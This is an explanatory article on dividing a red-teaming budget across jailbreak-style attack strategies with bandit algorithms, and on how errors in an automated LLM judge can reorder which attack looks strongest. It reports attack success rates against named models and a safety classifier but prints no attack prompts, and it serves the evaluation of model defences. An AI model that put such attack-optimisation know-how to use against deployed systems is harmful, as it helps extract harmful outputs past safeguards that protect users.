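# Bandit allocation of testing budgets across attack strategies when the measured reward is a proxy

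## The testing problem and its two objectives

A multi-armed bandit algorithm divides a limited number of trials among several options with unknown payoffs. It tries each option a little, keeps a running score, and shifts later trials towards the options that have scored well. This allocation problem goes back to work on medical trials in 1933, and websites now use these algorithms to choose headlines and advertisements. They are also used in red-teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking an AI model to learn what harmful behaviour an attacker could get out of it.

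The tester has T trials and K attack strategies, which are general methods for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Each trial applies one strategy to one harmful request and records the model's response. Expert review is slow and expensive, so the tester uses a *judge*, a classifier or language model, to decide whether each attack succeeded. The tester wants to find the strategy that causes real harm most often, but the bandit algorithm receives only the judge's verdicts, so it optimises the success rate according to the judge rather than the rate of real harm.

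### Why testers do not simply test everything

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies how to order attacks when attempts are scarce. It works with a library of 30 published attacks and argues that running a whole library in every setting is often prohibitively expensive. Rough arithmetic supports this. Running each of the 30 strategies once on 100 harmful requests takes 3,000 trials and still gives imprecise estimates, since the measured success rate of a strategy that works half the time has a standard error of 5 percentage points. To detect a 5-point difference between two such strategies at about two standard errors, the tester needs roughly 800 trials of each. The whole library would then take 24,000 trials against one model with one set of defences.

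The tester then has to repeat the work for the next model, because the results transfer poorly. In the same study, a fixed order based on past success rates broke through on the first attempt for 92% of requests to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 59% for Gemma-4-26B and 36% for GPT-5.2. Adding LlamaGuard, a classifier that screens for harmful content, to GPT-5.2 also changed which attacks worked best. The attack with the best historical record fell out of the top ten, and the one in seventh place became the best. The fixed order's success rate within five attempts fell from 77% to 19%. Most of that drop probably comes from the stronger defence, since the best adaptive method reached only 34.6% under the same conditions, but the outdated ranking clearly contributed too. Failed attempts also use up tokens. The fixed order used about 1,400 tokens per request on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where it usually succeeded at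 once, and about 13,300 on the protected GPT-5.2.

A tester facing a new model has some idea of which attacks might work but no reliable ranking of them. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes an attacking team in this position during a red-teaming competition. The team did not know each defender's weaknesses, had a limited number of interactions, and treated the choice of attack as a bandit problem. *Red-Bandit* (2025) suggests also using the algorithm's choices to diagnose which attack styles a particular model is weak against.

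### Arms, budgets and goals

Bandit problems are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of machines that look identical but pay out differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the basic model, in which an algorithm has K *arms* and T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and observes a reward between 0 and 1 for that arm alone. Here each arm is an attack strategy, and the reward is 1 if the judge marks the attack as successful and 0 if not. An arm's mean reward is then the probability that the judge marks an attempt as successful. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in the data that the judge marks as successful.

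The bandit model assumes that each arm's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution. In red teaming, this means the tester draws requests at random from a fixed pool and nobody updates the target model during the campaign.

The algorithm learns only about the arms it tries, so it faces a trade-off between *exploration* and *exploitation*. Suppose that strategy A succeeds once in its first two trials and strategy B fails twice. If the algorithm then always picks A because of its better record, it may never discover that B is the stronger attack. Continuing to divide trials equally would provide more information about B, but would also use much of the budget on strategies that earlier results suggest are weak.

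The right balance depends on the tester's goal. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) divides a strategy for finding the best arm into a rule for choosing the next arm, a rule for stopping and a rule for naming the winner. Under a *fixed budget*, the tester sets the number of trials, T, in advance, and the algorithm tries to minimize the probability of a wrong answer. Under *fixed confidence*, the tester sets a tolerable error probability δ, say 5%, and the algorithm runs until it can meet that standard, using as few trials as possible. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) distinguishes the fixed-budget setting, as a problem of allocating resources, from the fixed-confidence setting, as a problem of when to stop. Red-teaming mostly has a fixed budget, since money,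 access or a deadline usually determines T before the campaign begins.

There are also two ways to score the algorithm. *Regret* is the reward it loses over all T trials compared with always using the best arm. If the best strategy succeeds half the time and the algorithm collects 430 successes in 1,000 trials, its regret is about 70. *Misidentification* means naming an arm other than the best one when the budget runs out, regardless of how many successes the algorithm collected.

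These goals can conflict, and Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, illustrate the difference with two examples. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient who gets the worse treatment suffers, so regret during the trial matters. A cosmetics company testing several formulas for a cream cares only about the one it finally sells. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the tighter an algorithm's guarantee on regret, the worse the best guarantee it can offer on its final recommendation. An algorithm with very low regret rarely returns to an arm that looked bad early on, so it has little chance to discover that the early results were bad luck. This result concerns long campaigns. They also show that with small or moderate budgets, algorithms built for low regret can still give the better recommendation.

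Both cases occur in red-teaming. A team that scores points for each successful attack, or that collects successful attacks as training data, wants low regret. A tester who has to report a model's most serious weakness is in the same position as the cosmetics company. Even then, misidentifying the best strategy can be too strict a measure of failure, because it counts naming a strategy half a point worse than the best as an error, even though such a small difference will seldom matter.

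### One round of a campaign

Whichever goal the tester has, the campaign runs as a loop.

1. The algorithm chooses a strategy, using the scores so far and an allocation rule that differs from one algorithm to another.
2. The tester draws a harmful request from the pool, applies the strategy to it and records the target model's response. There is now a fact about whether the attack worked: experts who read the response would either confirm real harm in it or find none. Call this true outcome Z, equal to 1 or 0.
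3. The judge reads the response and returns a verdict Y, also 1 or 0. **This is where the proxy enters.**
4. The algorithm adds Y to the record of the chosen strategy. If the judge had marked 5 of that strategy's 12 earlier attempts as successes and marks this one too, the score rises from 5/12 to 6/13, or from 0.42 to 0.46.
5. The algorithm chooses again on the new scores. After T trials it names the strategy that it takes to be the best.

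Z no longer appears after the second step. If the response in this round was harmless but the judge mistakenly marked it harmful, the score still rises to 0.46, and the strategy becomes more likely to get the next trial. In an ordinary bandit problem, the tester doesn't observe the rewards the other arms would have given, and with an automated judge, the tester doesn't observe the true reward of the chosen arm either.

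### The true mean and the observed mean

Two averages for each arm are therefore in play. The first, θ_i, is the probability that an attempt with strategy i truly succeeds. It is the mean of Z for that arm, and it belongs to the *true objective*. The second, m_i, is the probability that the judge marks an attempt with strategy i as a success. It is the mean of Y, the *proxy reward*. The difference between them is the *bias* of the arm:

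b_i = m_i − θ_i

The judge's error rates determine this bias. Its *sensitivity*, q_1, is the share of true successes that it marks as successes, and its *specificity*, q_0, is the share of true failures that it marks as failures. A marked success is either a true success that the judge caught or a failure that it let through, so

m_i = q_1 θ_i + (1 − q_0)(1 − θ_i).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers a judge that misses 10% of true positives and wrongly accepts 30% of true negatives. If this judge scored red-teaming attacks, a strategy that never works would score 0.30, and one that works 10% of the time would score 0.36. The score would be correct only for a strategy that works 75% of the time. Above that rate it would be too low, so a strategy that works 90% of the time would score 0.84. Most attacks on a well-defended model fail,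 which gives the judge many failures to mislabel as successes, so we should expect its scores to be too high.

More trials do not reduce this bias. For the strategy with θ_i = 0.10 and m_i = 0.36, the measured score has a standard error of about 5 points after 100 trials and about half a point after 10,000. This *random error* averages out over many trials, but the bias stays at 26 points. The tester ends up with a narrow confidence interval around 0.36, and the true value of 0.10 is far outside it.

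The same distinction applies to the arm the algorithm finally recommends. Wang, Tzeng and Proutiere (2023), in *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, note that the probability of misidentification typically falls exponentially with T, though nobody has established the fastest rate an adaptive algorithm can achieve. When a judge supplies the reward, misidentification means failing to name the arm with the highest m_i. Whether that arm also has the highest θ_i does not depend on T.

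Bias does not affect the choice of arm if it preserves the arms' ranking. The *gap* between two arms is the difference between their means, on either the true or the proxy objective. Suppose strategy 1 has a true rate of 0.30 and a bias of 0.05, while strategy 2 has a true rate of 0.20 and a bias of 0.20. The true gap is 10 percentage points in favour of strategy 1. The observed means are 0.35 and 0.40, so the proxy gap is 5 percentage points in favour of strategy 2, and a larger budget makes the algorithm more likely to choose strategy 2, the worse arm.

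For this to happen, the bias has to differ enough between arms. There is decent evidence from a related problem that judges are this uneven. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models grade two other models' answers to exam questions and summarised each judge by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. On mathematics questions, the two models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but the same judge's raw scores for them differed by 4.6 points in the opposite direction. The models were practically tied, so the reversal itself did little harm. Fiedler compared models rather than attack strategies, but strategies can change the form of a response considerably, so a judge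 is unlikely to grade them all equally well.

### Goodhart's law

The general worry about optimising a proxy is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who came to it when one of his own equations failed. Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, and the Bank asked him to find out whether the demand for money was predictable. His results, published in 1970, suggested that demand had a fairly stable relationship with incomes and interest rates. The Bank used them as one argument for giving up direct controls on credit in 1971 and relying on interest rates instead. The amount of money in the economy, broadly measured, then grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than the equation implied.

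Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of the breakdown to the change of policy. Banks, now free to compete, offered deposit rates so high that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. Similar equations also failed in other developed countries, and the worst failure almost always involved whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen as its indicator. Goodhart turned this observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the following year, and Goodhart's paper was republished in 1984.

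*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the law's two common wordings. In the older one, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar one is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

A bandit is an optimiser because it uses the judge's scores to decide which strategy to test next and which to name at the end. If the judge's errors inflate some strategies' scores, the algorithm will favour those strategies, so the scores of the strategies it selects may not reflect harm.

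A *Goodhart failure* here means a loss on the true objective caused by stronger optimisation of the proxy. It takes several forms, and an imperfect proxy does not guarantee any of them. Karwowski and colleagues studied the problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a whole course of action from rewards. They optimised proxy rewards with increasing strength in small artificial environments and tracked the true reward. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell as optimisation continued. The failure was common in their environments but not the usual outcome. A red-teamer can learn little from the percentage itself, because it depends on the environments and proxies the study sampled.

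## How bandit algorithms divide a fixed budget

A bandit algorithm's allocation rule picks the strategy for the next trial, and so determines how strongly the algorithm favours high-scoring strategies. To compare the rules, suppose for now that the judge makes no mistakes, so the observed reward is what the tester wants to measure. Suppose also that four attack strategies, A, B, C and D, succeed in 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of attempts. The tester doesn't know these rates and has 200 trials to find the best strategy.

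### Choosing one trial at a time

The simplest rule, *uniform allocation*, always gives the next trial to the arm with the fewest trials so far, whatever the results. At the end, the tester names the arm with the highest observed mean. In the example, each strategy gets 50 trials. The difference between the observed rates of A and B has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the true gap of 10 points, so B has the higher observed rate about 15% of the time.

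Adaptive rules use the results as they come in. Suppose that after 40 trials A has 8 successes in 20, B has 3 in 10, C has 1 in 5 and D has none in 5.

*Epsilon-greedy* usually picks the arm with the highest observed mean, but with a small probability ε it picks an arm at random. With ε = 0.1, A gets the next trial with probability 0.925 (0.9 for having the highest mean, plus a quarter of 0.1), and the other three get it with probability 0.025 each. These probabilities don't depend on how promising or how well tested the other arms are, so D gets as much exploration as B.

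*Upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithms do take account of it. They follow a principle that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe as optimism in the face of uncertainty. For each arm, the algorithm works out the most favourable success rate that is still plausible given the arm's record, and it picks the arm for which this figure is highest. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the figure for arm i at trial t is

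(observed mean of arm i) + √(α ln t / (2n_i)),

where n_i is the number of trials arm i has had and α controls how much the algorithm explores. The second term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. For an arm with a given number of trials, the chance that the true mean exceeds this figure is at most t^(−α).

With α = 4, the figures for trial 41 are 0.40 + 0.61 = 1.01 for A, 1.16 for B, 0.20 + 1.22 = 1.42 for C and 1.22 for D. C gets the trial, even though its observed rate is half of A's, because its true rate could be much higher than five trials show. If C fails, its figure drops to 1.28, which is still the highest, so C gets the next trial too. If C fails again, D has the highest figure and gets the trial after that.

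*Thompson sampling*, which goes back to the 1933 work on medical trials, explores through random draws. It keeps a probability distribution over each arm's possible success rates, draws one value from each distribution, and picks the arm with the highest value. When rewards are 0 or 1, the Beta distribution is the convenient choice. An untried arm starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats all success rates as equally likely, and after s successes and f failures its distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f).

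In the example, A has Beta(9, 13), with a mean of 0.41, and B has Beta(4, 8), with a mean of 0.33. C has Beta(2, 5) and D has Beta(1, 6). Suppose the four draws are 0.37, 0.41, 0.22 and 0.09. B has the highest draw, so it gets the trial. If the trial succeeds, B's distribution becomes Beta(5, 8) and its mean rises to 0.38. An arm with few trials has a wide distribution, so it occasionally produces a high draw and gets another trial. As results accumulate, the distributions narrow and the weaker arms get trials less and less often.

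UCB and the usual analysis of Thompson sampling assume that each arm's success rate stays fixed. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi contrast this with a rigged casino, whose owner sets each machine's payout before every round and may watch how the gambler plays. A red-teamer would be in a similar position if the developer kept patching the model during the campaign. The standard algorithm for this setting is *EXP3*, which gives each arm a weight and picks arms at random, mostly in proportion to the weights. When an arm earns a reward, EXP3 divides the reward by the probability of picking that arm, then multiplies the arm's weight by an exponential function of the result. A success by an arm with a 25% chance of being picked therefore counts as 4, which makes up for the rounds in which the algorithm didn't try it. The choices must be random because an opponent who could predict the next one could make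 sure that it failed. EXP3 learns more slowly when the success rates are stable, since its guaranteed regret grows with the square root of T instead of its logarithm.

### Eliminating arms in rounds

Another family of algorithms divides the budget into phases of fixed length and drops the weakest arms after each phase. These algorithms are designed only to identify the best arm.

Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced *Successive Rejects*, which drops one arm at a time. It has K − 1 phases. By the end of phase k, every surviving arm has had

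n_k = (T − K) / (L · (K + 1 − k)) trials, rounded up, with L = 1/2 + (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K).

The algorithm then drops the arm with the lowest observed mean, and the last remaining arm is its answer. The constant L scales the phases to fit the budget.

In the example, L is 1.583 and T − K is 196, so the first phase gives each arm 196/(1.583 × 4) = 30.9 trials, rounded up to 31. If the arms score 13, 9, 6 and 4 successes, arm D, with 4, is eliminated. The remaining three get 11 more trials each, for a total of 42 each, and the weakest is eliminated. The last two get 20 more each, for a total of 62 each. The four arms together use 31 + 42 + 62 + 62 = 197 trials, leaving three unused.

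*Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduced Sequential Halving, which drops half of the arms after each round. With K arms, it needs log₂ K rounds, rounded up, and splits the budget equally among them. The example has two rounds of 100 trials. Each of the four arms gets 25 trials in the first round, and each of the two remaining arms gets 50 more in the second. If the first-round successes are 11, 6, 7 and 2, then A and C advance and B is permanently eliminated, even though B is really better than C.

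The original version of Sequential Halving ranks arms only on the current round's results, whereas Successive Rejects keeps all earlier results in each arm's average (Khair and Komiyama, 2026, *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms*). In the example, discarding the first round's results means that the final comparison uses 50 trials per arm rather than 75.

The table compares the three fixed schedules. Its trial counts and regret assume that the weaker arms drop out in the right order. Regret is the sum, over all arms, of each arm's gap multiplied by its number of trials. The error probabilities are rough estimates from a normal approximation.

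| Rule | Trials for A, B, C, D | Regret (successes lost) | Chance of naming the wrong arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform allocation | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 30 | 15% |
| Successive Rejects | 62, 62, 42, 31 | 24 | 12% |
| Sequential Halving | 75, 75, 25, 25 | 20 | 15%, or 12% if it keeps the first round's results |

With four arms, the algorithms differ little. Elimination helps more when there are many arms and most are clearly bad. With 30 strategies and 3,000 trials, uniform allocation gives each strategy 100 trials. Successive Rejects gives each of its last two strategies 425 trials, and Sequential Halving gives each of its last two a total of 585 over five rounds.

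Uniform allocation is still competitive with adaptive algorithms. *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing* (Wang, Ariu and Proutiere, 2024) studies rewards of 0 and 1, as in red-teaming. It proves that with two arms, no algorithm that does at least as well as uniform allocation on every problem does better on any, measured by how fast the error probability shrinks as T grows. It also shows that uniform allocation beats Successive Rejects with three arms whose means are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, though Successive Rejects needs only about 1% more trials to reach the same very low error. In each of seven simulated problems with 4 to 30 arms, Audibert and colleagues found that Successive Rejects made substantially fewer errors than uniform allocation. I expect the simulations to be the better guide for a library of 30 attacks, but a tester comparing two attacks can split the budget in half.

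### Low regret and a good final answer

UCB, Thompson sampling and EXP3 aim to collect as much reward as possible along the way. UCB does this very well in the long run. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that with α above 2, its regret stays below the sum, over all the inferior arms, of

(2α / gap) · ln T + α/(α − 2).

The bound is useless for a short campaign. In the example, with α = 4, it is about 783 lost successes, but a tester who used all 200 trials on D would lose only 60. The bound matters because it shows that regret grows at most logarithmically with the number of trials, T. To keep regret growing this slowly, the algorithm can give each inferior arm only about ln T trials, times a constant that depends on the gap.

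Giving so few trials to arms that look weak limits how reliably the algorithm can identify the best arm. The best strategy, A, fails in all of its first n trials with probability 0.6^n. If the algorithm gives an arm that looks this weak only c · ln T trials, the probability that all of them fail is 0.6^(c ln T), or T^(−0.51c), which falls only as a power of T. Under uniform allocation, A gets T/4 trials, and the probability that all of them fail is 0.6^(T/4), which falls exponentially in T.

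The theorem by Bubeck and colleagues on the conflict between the two goals generalises this argument. It uses *simple regret*, the difference between the best arm's mean and the mean of the arm that the algorithm returns at the end. If an algorithm guarantees regret of order ε(T) on every problem, then on some problems its expected simple regret is at least (Δ/2) · e^(−D·ε(T)), where Δ is the smallest gap and D is a constant that depends on the problem. When ε(T) is ln T, this lower bound is (Δ/2) · T^(−D), a power of T. Simple regret can decline at the fastest possible rate only if every arm receives a number of trials proportional to the budget.

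How much this matters depends on the length of the campaign. If the observed rates in the example stayed close to the true ones, UCB with α = 4 would give A, B, C and D about 87, 53, 35 and 25 of the 200 trials. That is a reasonable allocation for finding the best arm, and close to what the elimination algorithms do. Audibert and colleagues also designed UCB-E, a version of UCB for identifying the best arm, which replaces the slowly growing logarithm with a constant proportional to T. With their recommended constant, UCB-E would explore more than ordinary UCB in the example only once T exceeds about 5,900.

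Greedier rules can go wrong much sooner. A strategy that truly works half the time has a 17% chance of succeeding in 3 or fewer of its first 10 trials. If B were such a strategy, and A kept the highest measured success rate, epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 would give B only about 4 of the remaining 160 trials.

Most campaigns have to report the model's worst weakness. In these campaigns, a failed attack only uses up a trial, so Successive Rejects and Sequential Halving suit them better than rules designed to keep regret low.

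Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, object that the probability of misidentification depends on the smallest gap, so it is usually uninformative until the budget is very large. They instead analyse the probability that Sequential Halving returns an arm more than ε worse than the best, for any tolerance ε the tester chooses. This ε is unrelated to the one in epsilon-greedy, and the algorithm doesn't need to know it.

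Their analysis measures the difficulty of the problem with a single number, and the budget has to grow in proportion to it. In the example, this number is 200 if the tester will accept only A, and 75 if the tester will also accept B, which is 10 points worse. A library of 30 attacks may well have several that are nearly tied for best, and separating them could use up most of the budget.

### What the error bound guarantees

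Audibert and colleagues prove that Successive Rejects names the wrong arm with probability at most

K(K − 1)/2 · exp(−(T − K) / (L · H2)).

H2 measures how hard the problem is. It is the largest value of i/Δᵢ² over i = 2 to K, where i is an arm's rank from best to worst and Δᵢ is its gap to the best arm. H2 is large when gaps are small or when many arms are close to the best.

The proof starts from the fact that at least one of the k worst arms remains when the algorithm chooses which arm to drop at the end of phase k. It can therefore drop the best arm only if one of those k arms has scored at least as well. By Hoeffding's inequality, each of these k possible events has a probability of at most exp(−n_k · gap²). There are K(K − 1)/2 such events over all the phases, and the phase lengths ensure that each has a probability of at most exp(−(T − K)/(L · H2)).

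In the example, H2 is the largest of 2/0.10² = 200, 3/0.20² = 75 and 4/0.30² = 44, so it is 200. With 200 trials, the exponent is −196/(1.583 × 200) = −0.62, and the bound is 6 × 0.54 = 3.2. This bound is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. It drops below 1 only at about 570 trials and below 5% at about 1,520.

The algorithm's actual error at T = 200 is about 12%, much lower than its guarantee. The bound is loose partly because Hoeffding's inequality must cover every distribution of rewards between 0 and 1. The inequality only limits the chance that B overtakes A after 62 trials each to 54%, while the real chance is about 12%. The bound also counts six possible upsets as if each were as likely as the worst.

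For the same reason, a tester shouldn't choose between algorithms by comparing their bounds at realistic budgets. *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (Parupudi and Ghatak, 2025) gives bounds for uniform allocation, Successive Rejects and Sequential Halving. In the four-arm example, its bound for uniform allocation falls below 5% at about 3,300 trials, while its bound for Sequential Halving doesn't do so until about 15,300. The Sequential Halving bound is weaker because its proof has worse constants, and the estimates at T = 200 show that the algorithm doesn't need ten times the budget of Successive Rejects.

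A related measure of difficulty, H1, gives a more useful rule of thumb. It is the sum of 1/gap² over all the arms, with the best arm assigned the smallest gap. Audibert and colleagues ran most of their simulations with a budget close to H1, and the better algorithms found the best arm with reasonable probability. In the example H1 is 236, so 200 is about the smallest budget that gives a tester a reasonable chance of finding the best arm. The tester can't calculate H1 beforehand because the gaps are unknown, but can calculate it for the smallest gap that would matter in practice.

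### What no algorithm can achieve

The dependence on unknown gaps also limits what any algorithm can guarantee. Let H be the sum of 1/gap² over the inferior arms only, which is 136 in the example. Under fixed confidence, an algorithm needs on the order of H · ln(1/δ) trials to reduce its error probability to a small δ, and it doesn't need H as an input. Researchers therefore expected some fixed-budget algorithm to achieve an error probability of about exp(−T/H).

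Carpentier and Locatelli disproved this in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*. They show that for every algorithm there is at least one problem on which its error probability is at least

1/6 · exp(−400 · T / (ln K · H)).

The ln K in the denominator arises because the difficulty of the problem is unknown in advance. A fixed-confidence algorithm can keep sampling if the arms turn out to be close together. A fixed-budget algorithm has to allocate trials to weak-looking arms before it is clear whether the other arms will need them. For 30 strategies, ln K is 3.4, so the hardest problems require a budget larger by a factor of that order.

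The proof considers K possible problems, each with a different best arm. The algorithm knows exactly what all K problems look like and only has to work out which one it faces, but it still can't do well on all of them.

The theorem gives no usable number for a small campaign. It covers classes of problems whose upper limit on H is at least 11K², and it requires a budget that grows with the square of that limit. With four arms, the smallest budget it covers is a little over 300 trials. The constant 400 also makes the guaranteed minimum error vanishingly small in most cases. The theorem does show that no algorithm can improve on the error bound of Successive Rejects across all problems by more than a constant factor in the exponent, because that bound contains the same logarithm.

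UCB-E avoids the logarithm if the tester can supply a good upper limit on H, but a tester facing a new model rarely can. Wang and colleagues (2023) propose Continuous Rejects, which can drop an arm after any trial once it has fallen far enough behind, instead of waiting for the end of a phase. They prove a better guarantee for it than for Successive Rejects, and it made fewer errors in their simulations.

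### A better schedule for Successive Rejects

Even a constant factor in the exponent can multiply the required budget several times. In October 2026, Khair and Komiyama calculated the size of this factor for Successive Rejects and how much of it a better schedule can recover. They measure how fast the error probability falls as T grows, adjust for difficulty using H, and take the worst case over all problems. Their results on the best possible rate are for normally distributed rewards with equal variance, so they apply only approximately to rewards that record only success or failure.

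By this measure, the original algorithm achieves at least a quarter of the best rate any algorithm can achieve, and its share falls towards a quarter as the number of arms grows. Khair and Komiyama change only the phase lengths, and their version achieves at least eleven twelfths of the best rate.

The improvement comes from running fewer trials in the early phases. The best arm is dropped while s arms remain only if it scores below all s − 1 others, which is unlikely when s is large, even after few trials. In the final phase, only one other arm has to outscore it, so this comparison needs the most evidence. The new schedule makes the number of trials per arm at each stage proportional to 2s/(s − 1)², while the original makes it proportional to 1/s.

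In the four-arm example, the new schedule gives the arms 17, 29, 76 and 76 trials, while the original gives them 31, 42, 62 and 62. The gain is modest with so few arms, as the worst-case rate is only about 1.2 times the original. With 30 arms it is about 1.8 times the original, so for very small error probabilities the tester would need a little over half the budget that the original schedule requires.

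These results apply to large budgets and worst cases. Khair and Komiyama also prove a bound for finite budgets, but in the example it falls below 5% only at about 1,750 trials, later than the original bound. In simulations, which are more informative about realistic budgets, they compared the two schedules on twelve problems with 31 to 80 arms, running each 10,000 times. The new schedule made fewer errors on ten of the problems, and the difference was statistically significant on nine of those. On a problem derived from film ratings, its error rate was 18.3%, compared with 24.9% for the other schedule.

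The new schedule did much worse on one problem, which had one arm with a mean of 1 and 39 arms with a mean of 0.8. Its error was 15.9%, against 5.0% for the original. It gave each arm only 27 trials before the first elimination, while the original gave 53. With so many equally strong rivals, the best arm may be eliminated early, and then the extra trials saved for the final don't help. A tester who expects a few strong attacks and many weak ones should probably use the new schedule. If most of the library performs about equally well, the original is safer.

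All of these guarantees assume that the observed mean is the quantity of interest. The gaps in H, H1 and H2 are gaps between observed means. If the judge's success rates are 40% for strategy A and 30%, 20% and 10% for the other three, Successive Rejects with 1,520 trials will select A with probability of about 95% or more, whether or not A has the highest θ_i.

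## How judge errors change the ranking of attacks

If a judge has the same error rates for every attack, its errors usually don't change the ranking and only increase the number of trials the tester needs. Error rates that differ between attacks can make a weaker attack rank first.

The formula for the observed success rate has so far used one sensitivity, q_1, and one specificity, q_0, for all attacks. If each attack has its own, Se_i and Sp_i, it becomes

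m_i = Se_i θ_i + (1 − Sp_i)(1 − θ_i).

The first term is the share of attempts that succeed and that the judge marks as successes, and the second is the share that are false alarms.

### Equal errors shrink the gaps

Suppose that the two rates are the same for every attack. The formula then becomes m_i = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) θ_i, and the constant cancels when the tester compares two attacks:

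m_i − m_j = (Se + Sp − 1)(θ_i − θ_j).

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) identifies the factor Se + Sp − 1 as Youden's J, a measure from diagnostic testing that Fiedler also used. If J is positive, the attacks keep their order. If it is zero, every attack gets the same score, and if it is negative, the order reverses.

Suppose the four strategies truly succeed in 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of attempts, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.75. J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is then 0.65, and the judge marks 51%, 44.5%, 38% and 31.5% of the attempts as successes. The ranking is still correct, but the gap between the best two strategies falls from 10 points to 6.5. The number of trials needed to separate two strategies grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so the tester needs about 1/0.65² = 2.4 times as many. The difficulty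 measure H2 rises by the same factor, from 200 to about 473. J² also appears in Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance of a success rate after correction for judge error.

This rule of thumb can badly underestimate the number of extra trials needed when most attacks fail. A score of 0 or 1 varies most when both values are equally likely, and false alarms push low measured success rates towards 50%. With the same judge, attacks with true success rates of 5% and 2% score about 28% and 26%. The variance of the scores is six times what it would be with a perfect judge, so the tester needs about 14 times as many trials, rather than the 2.4 times given by the rule.

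The extra noise also matters for choosing a judge. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the judge with the highest J rather than the highest accuracy, and illustrate this with data in which 8.3% of responses break the rules. One judge catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the acceptable responses. The other catches 57% and clears 92%, which gives it higher accuracy but a lower J, 0.49 against 0.61. For attacks that succeed about 8% of the time, both judges need about the same number of trials, because the first preserves more of each gap but its false alarms make its scores noisier. Still, in their simulations, where violation rates ranged from 1% to 50%, choosing by J found the best judge for ranking models 75% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy.

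### Unequal errors can reverse the order

Now let the judge have more trouble with one attack than with the others.

| Strategy | True rate θ | Sensitivity | Specificity | Real successes marked | False alarms | Observed rate m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.270 | 0.035 | 0.305 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.180 | 0.200 | 0.380 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.0475 | 0.0925 |

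The judge ranks B first, although A succeeds in 30% of attempts and B in only 20%. The judge marks a quarter of B's failures as successes, which adds 20 points to B's score. B ranks above A whenever the judge's specificity on B is below about 84%. A routine check of the judge might not raise any concern, because its overall accuracy is 89% if each strategy gets the same number of trials.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows that the error in a comparison between two attacks equals the difference between their biases. The bias is 0.5 points for A and 18 points for B, so A's true lead of 10 points becomes a measured deficit of 7.5. Epidemiologists call this problem differential misclassification, and Crayton traces the algebra back to 1954. Biases also differ between attacks when the judge's error rates are equal, because a weak attack gives the judge more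 failures to mislabel. This narrows the gaps between attacks but cannot reverse them.

A tester cannot detect the reversal from the verdicts alone. B's score of 0.38 fits both a true rate of 0.20 with a specificity of 0.75 and a true rate of 0.39 with a specificity of 0.95, and in the second case B is the best attack. Running more trials does not help, because both cases lead to the same expected score.

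Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove a similar result for judges that compare answers in pairs. If a judge favours longer answers, for example, we cannot tell from its verdicts how much of an answer's advantage comes from quality and how much from length. In their data, collecting 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about this split. They could recover the split by showing the judge the same content in two styles, or test an assumption about it with a few trusted labels.

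### A range for the true gap

A tester who doesn't know the error rates for each attack may still be able to bound how much they differ between attacks. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, October 2026), a paper from the music-streaming company Spotify, works out what such a bound implies. The paper is about when a team can release a product change based on an automated evaluation, without first testing it on users. It compares an old and a new version of a product, but the same mathematics applies to two attacks.

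Let attack 0 be the reference and attack 1 its rival. Write λ_0 for Se_0 + Sp_0 − 1, η_e for the difference in sensitivity, Se_1 − Se_0, and η_p for the difference in specificity, Sp_1 − Sp_0. Substituting these into the formula for m_i gives

m_1 − m_0 = λ_0(θ_1 − θ_0) + η_e θ_1 − η_p(1 − θ_1).

The first term is the true gap, shrunk as before. The other two are the distortion. Their weights, θ_1 and 1 − θ_1, add up to 1, so the distortion cannot be larger than η, the larger of the two differences in absolute value. The true gap θ_1 − θ_0 therefore lies between

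(m_1 − m_0 − η) / λ_0 and (m_1 − m_0 + η) / λ_0.

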